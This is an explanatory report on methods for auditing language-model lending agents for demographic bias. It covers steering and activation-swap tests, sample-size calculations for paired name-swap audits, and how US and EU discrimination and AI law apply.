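These studies, like Karvonen and Marks's hiring results, make it hard to defend a general claim of fairness based on a single probe that found no bias. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend testing a model's internals as well as its outputs. They suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that injecting demographic differences doesn't systematically change decisions.

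But a decision that changes under steering shows only that the concept *can* affect the model's decision. In the mortgage study, adding the difference once, about 1 percent of the size of a typical activation, is enough on average to bring a White-named file to the activations of its Black-named twin, and the model approves those twins just as often. The reversals came from adding up to 40 times the difference, or roughly 40 percent of the size of a typical activation. A model that never uses race in ordinary lending might well fail the proposed test at that strength.

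Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show how much the strength of an intervention can matter. They studied an internal feature of Gemma 2 2B that is more active when the model doesn't recognise a name. Other researchers had linked this feature to the model's declining to answer. Strong steering along the feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent. Che and Li then changed the feature only at the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while pushing it far beyond that range raised the share by 12 points.

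Their remedy is to copy values between real inputs. Suppose that, under some prompt, an agent approves 70 percent of files with women's names and 60 percent of the same files with men's names. The evaluator can make two swaps:

- **Installation** copies the gender value from the woman's file into the man's. If approvals rise from 60 to 69 percent, that value is enough to reproduce nine tenths of the gap.
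- **Removal** copies the man's value into the woman's file. If approvals fall only from 70 to 69 percent, the agent barely depends on the value at that point.

Installing a direction and removing it can give very different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing a direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar names reproduced 89 percent of the natural difference in declined questions, while removing it eliminated 7 percent. For a similar direction in Gemma, the figures were 27 and 61 percent. A model may still use a concept when the removal figure is low, because another part of the model may carry the same information. This is a particular concern for race. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that one open model stored a patient's gender in a few places but spread race more widely.

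Both swaps are meant to explain a gap, and Gemma showed almost none under the ordinary mortgage prompt. An evaluator could still erase the race direction from ordinary applications and compare individual decisions, in case the model uses race in opposite ways that cancel out on average. The swaps would be more informative under the rewritten instructions that produced the 27.6-point gap. If removing the race direction closed most of that gap, the instructions would have worked partly through the direction found by steering. Tripathy and Buckmann inferred this connection but did not test it.

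Even at normal strength, an intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network does not use on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a tiny network that sorts inputs into A and B by adding up the outputs of three units. Ordinary A inputs switch on the first or second unit, and ordinary B inputs switch on none. Adding the average difference between A and B once to one of the B inputs makes the network answer A, but only because the third unit switches on, which never happens with an ordinary input.

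Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant routes in four language models to test whether evaluators could detect such cases. On a pronoun task, checking how close the altered activations were to normal ones did worse than guessing. A better check held later neurons to their values in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In the original models, without planted routes, this check flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions.

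That result is reassuring about moderate interventions. However, Liu and Chen added at most five times the average difference, the smallest nonzero multiple in the mortgage study. The check also missed nearly all the planted routes in which each neuron stayed within its normal range but the combination was unusual.

Cyberey and colleagues' method is less likely to steer too strongly, because it limits λ to a range the model produced on real sentences. But those sentences were about gender, and a first name in a long loan file may move the activations much less. The evaluator can measure how far real male and female names move the activations in that file, then steer only within that range. If decisions change within the range, and removing the gender concept reduces a gap between ordinary applications, the evaluator has good evidence that the model uses the concept. If decisions change only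 far outside the range, the result is a reason to search for prompts that might trigger the dependence, but it doesn't show discrimination against applicants.

### Who can run these tests

Every steering result above comes from an open model with at most 14 billion parameters. A lender that runs an open model can do all of these tests itself, but outside auditors of commercial models usually cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to such models' internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Developers have a security reason to be cautious about giving access, since activations can help someone reconstruct parts of a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests reducing the risk by letting evaluators work on site, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's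 servers.

A few organisations are starting to get more access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, although Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Such arrangements may not help someone auditing a lender, since GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends that they begin with how developers monitor, secure and align the AI they use internally.

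Access to a model's internals may matter less for measuring a gap between groups than for detecting deception by the developer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and estimated how differently each treated two groups. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to internals did. But access was decisive for determining whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. These classifiers are far simpler than a language model, so the relative value of access could differ for a lending agent.

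## Designing and reporting an audit

Suppose a bank uses a language model agent to decide personal loan applications. The agent reads the application, looks up the applicant's bank records with a tool, and approves or refuses the loan. A consumer group complains that the agent turns down people whose names sound Black. The bank and its results are invented, but an evaluator could take the same steps with a real lender.

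### The claim and its assumptions

The evaluator begins by writing the claim in one sentence: across this bank's applicants, replacing a name typical of White Americans with one typical of Black Americans lowers the approval rate. This claim is about the effect of changing the prompt, so testing it requires no assumptions about how race affects income or savings. The test is valid only if the name is the only difference between the two versions of the prompt, the agent starts each run with an empty memory, and the bank doesn't change the model or its instructions partway through.

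If the complaint were that the whole procedure disadvantages Black applicants, the evaluator would also have to draw a causal diagram before seeing any results. The evaluator might assume, for example, that race affects where people live and what they inherit, and that both affect their credit history. If the question were what refused applicants could do to get a loan, the evaluator would need the equations and a list of actions those applicants could take.

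The table shows the least that each kind of claim requires.

| Claim | Minimum design | Causal model of applicants' lives? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision on this file depends on these words | Many runs of two versions that differ only in those words | No |
| The agent reacts to the group that the words signal | The same, plus matched rewordings, several cues, and names with similar class associations | No |
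| The agent approves one set of names less often across this bank's applicants | Two versions of each application in a random sample, and a primary test fixed beforehand | No |
| Any such gap is smaller than a stated size | The same, plus a size fixed beforehand, an interval that lies within it, and a planted disparity that the audit detects | No |
| The name changes what the agent looks up | Edits at the start and just before the decision, with working tools | No |
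| This fact was one of several sufficient reasons for a refusal | Edits to the refused file and to a corrected file that the agent approves, or a factorial design | No |
| The agent gives a field too much weight | An evidence reference | No, but data on what the field predicts |
| Approval rates differ between groups | Real decisions and the applicants' real groups, with no edits | No |
| Belonging to the group lowers a person's chance of approval overall | Counterfactual files that include the effects of group membership, under each plausible diagram | Yes |
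| This applicant would get the loan after taking a certain action | A prediction of everything the action changes, evidence that the applicant can take it, and a run of the agent that will judge the new application | Yes |

### Files, cues and formats

The evaluator draws a random sample of the bank's recent applications and removes names and other details that identify people or signal their race. Gaebler and colleagues also removed mentions of a husband, a wife or being a parent from their real job applications. Because some colleges signal race or gender, they replaced every applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. In a loan file, the name may also appear in the email address, the payslips and the bank records that the agent fetches, so the evaluator has to change it in all of them.

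The evaluator gives each version of an application a new name, so neither is the bank's original text. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty pairs of first and last names for each combination of race and gender, which is a sensible number here too. The evaluator should also choose names that people rate as similar in class and familiarity. To check that the model recognises the cue, the evaluator asks it in a separate conversation to state each applicant's race and gender. The models in Gaebler and colleagues' study usually gave the intended answer more than 90 percent of the time.

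The audit needs at least one cue for race besides names, because different cues can give opposite results. The evaluator could add a sentence to the covering letter about volunteering with a Black or a White community organisation, and report that result separately from the result for names.

The audit should mainly use the bank's own format, in which the agent sees one application at a time and approves or refuses it. Separate runs that ask for a score from 0 to 100 can show smaller effects. An agent that ranks applicants would also need a disguised ranking test. Every prompt should include the bank's own instructions, because the text surrounding an application can create a gap between groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that job advertisements with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores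 that six small open models gave non-White candidates.

### Controls

For the main test, the agent judges five versions of each application:

- one with a White-associated name;
- one with a Black-associated name of the same gender;
- one with a different White-associated name;
- one with the first White-associated name and a few words reworded elsewhere;
- an exact copy of the first version.

The exact copy measures chance variation in the agent's decisions, and the reworded version measures sensitivity to wording. *Compared to What?* required each paraphrase to change the same share of tokens as the targeted edit, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, it used the closest paraphrase that changed less text than the edit. The procedure is available as a software package called cfprompt. A name can't be paraphrased, so the second White-associated name is the closer comparison.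 It shows how often the agent changes its decision when the name changes but the racial group does not.

The evaluator should also plant a disparity of known size, because an audit that misses it could also miss a real one. An easy way is to take a copy of the results, turn some approvals of Black-named applications into refusals so that their approval rate falls by 2 percentage points, and give the copy to an analyst who doesn't know about the change. This tests only the analysis. To test the whole audit, the evaluator can instruct a second copy of the agent to require a slightly higher income from applicants with certain names.

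### The primary test and the sample size

Before the main runs, the evaluator writes down one primary test, the number of applications, and the stopping rule. Here the primary test compares how often the agent, in its normal format, approves the White-named and Black-named versions. The standard choice is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same decision and checks whether the remaining pairs differ mostly in one direction.

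Let a be the share of all pairs in which changing the White name to a Black one turns an approval into a refusal, and b the share in which it turns a refusal into an approval. The number of pairs required is approximately

n = [z₁√(a + b) + z₂√(a + b − (a − b)²)]² ÷ (a − b)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

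Suppose a pilot on other applications suggests that a is 4 percent and b is 2 percent. Then a + b is 0.06 and a − b is 0.02, so

n = [1.96 × 0.2449 + 0.84 × 0.2441]² ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 0.470 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,175

The evaluator rounds this up to 1,200 applications. With five versions of each, the main test takes 6,000 runs.

An audit with many comparisons needs more pairs. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* planned 36 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance level by 36, which leaves about 0.14 percent for each comparison. This raises the critical value z₁ to about 3.20 and the number of pairs needed to about 2,440.

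Researchers disagree about which comparisons to group together when correcting for multiple testing. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* corrects for all 36 comparisons at once, using a less strict method than Bonferroni's. Kitahara and Yamaguchi correct only within each of their four experiments, reasoning that each addresses a different question. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results, because afterward they could pick whichever gives the answer they prefer.

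Randomness in the agent's decisions also raises the number of pairs needed. If a multi-step agent changes its decision in 34 percent of pairs, mostly by chance, detecting the same 2-point difference takes about 6,700 pairs. Averaging several runs of each version lowers that number.

### Why reruns are not new pairs

The formula assumes independent pairs, so it doesn't apply to a dozen invented applicants run about a hundred times each, although that design would be much easier. Pairs from the same applicant are not independent. If one applicant is close to the cut-off and the agent reacts to the name, it will probably react on most of the reruns. The reruns measure that applicant's result more precisely, but they don't show how the agent treats anyone else.

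A standard approximation shows the cost. With m applicants, r pairs of runs for each, and a correlation of ρ between the results of pairs from the same applicant,

effective number of pairs = m × r ÷ [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

Twelve applicants with 98 pairs each make 1,176 pairs. Even if ρ is 0.1, these carry only as much information as about 110 independent pairs, and more reruns cannot raise that number above 12 ÷ 0.1 = 120. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same file, ρ is 1 and the effective number of pairs is twelve, however often the evaluator runs them.

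Gaebler and colleagues treated all the versions of one real application as a single cluster when they calculated their intervals, which gave them 801 clusters. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* uses twelve profiles in each field and lists this as a limitation. Leaving out any one profile barely changed its main results, so no single profile produced them, but the results could still differ for profiles unlike those tested.

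Each of the twenty names will appear in dozens of applications, so the evaluator should also account for this repetition in the analysis, then rerun the analysis with each name left out in turn.

### Reporting the result

Suppose the agent approves 60 percent of the White-named versions. Changing to a Black name turns 48 approvals into refusals and 24 refusals into approvals. The report could then state:

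> Across 1,200 applications, replacing a White-associated name with a Black-associated one lowered the approval rate from 60 to 58 percent, a difference of 2.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.6 to 3.4, p = 0.005).

This result would be significant if it came from the single primary test, but not if it were one of 36 comparisons under the Bonferroni correction. The sentence describes an effect of names, and the evaluator should claim that the agent reacted to race only if the second cue gives a similar result and the names are similar in class. The report should also give the number of changes in each direction for every control. It should include the names, the full instructions, examples of the paraphrases, the model version and the dates of the runs.

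Now suppose the changes had split evenly, 36 in each direction. The difference would be zero, but with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 1.4 points, so "no bias found" would be a poor summary. The detection limit, the smallest gap that the audit had an 80 percent chance of finding, is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 2.0 points. If the evaluator had decided beforehand that a gap of up to 1.5 points was tolerable, the usual equivalence test would rule out anything larger, because the 90 percent interval is −1.2 to 1.2. With 200 applications and the same rate of changes, the detection limit would have been almost 5 points, and a null result would have been weak evidence against the complaints.

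If the evaluator adds applications after seeing the results, the report should say so and give the original result as well.

### New York's hiring audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known legal audit requirement in this area, an independent auditor must calculate and publish an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for a racial or gender group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. The law does not require a counterfactual test. It covers automated tools for employment decisions, so it would not apply to the bank's lending agent. It has been in effect since July 2023, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

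Because the ratio compares different people, it can be low when the agent ignores names but the groups have different qualifications, and close to 1 when a penalty on names cancels out a difference in qualifications. It is also insensitive to small differences. A fall from 60 to 58 percent gives a ratio of 0.97, far above 0.80, the level below which the ratio is treated as a warning.

Laws increasingly require audits of AI systems without explaining how to do one. Gaebler and colleagues argue that correspondence experiments could fill this gap. An experiment that changes only the cue can separate the model's reaction from real differences between applicants. According to Knowledge at Wharton, when the researchers extended their study to 11 models, the impact ratios were still too imprecise to settle the matter.

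They also acknowledge that a model's results in one setting may not carry over to another task or group of applicants, which limits their proposal. Each use needs its own audit, so a developer couldn't test a model once and certify it for every bank.

The other limit is that a name swap can miss the effects of other details in a file. An agent that deletes names before reading will pass the test, yet the remaining details may still reveal the applicant's race. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from their applications, models could still infer race and gender, and the impact ratios hardly changed. They therefore call the experiment "typically a conservative measure of disparate impact". It is conservative when the remaining details work against the same group as the name, but not when an agent favours women's names and penalises career breaks. A better law would require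 both the impact ratio, to find differences in outcomes, and the experiment, to check whether the agent's reaction to a cue contributes to them.

Better tests alone might not change much, however. Gaebler and colleagues point out that Local Law 144 imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit finds a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. They cite a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. In a note to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection will enforce the law more aggressively.

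### American lending law

Two legal ideas matter for the bank. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more, without adequate justification. The name test is closer to a test for disparate treatment, and comparing approval rates is closer to a test for disparate impact.

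Federal regulators have largely abandoned disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Its new rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, ends liability for disparate impact under that act (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The bureau's rule may not last, because two organisations challenged it in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

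This makes the name test more useful to the bank, but approval rates still matter. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep analysing disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The name test also might not satisfy a regulator looking for intent. It shows that the agent's decisions depend on the name, but a lawyer would still have to connect that to a decision by the bank.

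Regulation B also requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell them that they can ask for these. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* does not include these notices among the three subjects it says the new rule amends. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, but does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would lead to an approval.

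A counterfactual probe can help check the reasons given in a loan refusal notice. If the notice lists high debt as a reason, the evaluator lowers the debt in the file and runs the agent again. If the agent then approves the loan, that is good evidence that the reason is real. If it still refuses, the debt may be one of several sufficient reasons, so the evaluator should also test the debt in a file where the other problems have been corrected. Even if the reasons pass this check, the notice isn't advice on how to get the loan.

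### European duties and dates

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring for loans and CV-sorting software as examples, and the act's Annex III also lists the triage of emergency patients. Providers of these systems must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

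These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices. A private bank that starts using its agent before December 2027 is exempt until it significantly changes the agent's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

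Under strict conditions, the amended act also lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. An evaluator needs to know applicants' ethnicity to compare approval rates by ethnicity, but not to swap invented names.

No official European standard yet specifies how to test for bias. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Systems that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the act. Kitahara and Yamaguchi present their audit procedure as a way to meet the act's duties on documentation and risk management, but until the remaining standards appear, using their procedure or the one described here does not create that presumption.

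The AI Act's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) lets people significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and the main elements of the decision. But the section of the act that classifies systems as high-risk applies only from December 2027, so a bank could argue that it doesn't owe these explanations yet. The article does not require a counterfactual or advice on how to get a different decision, so a bank that tells an applicant "you would have been approved with a salary of €40,000" is promising more than the article requires.
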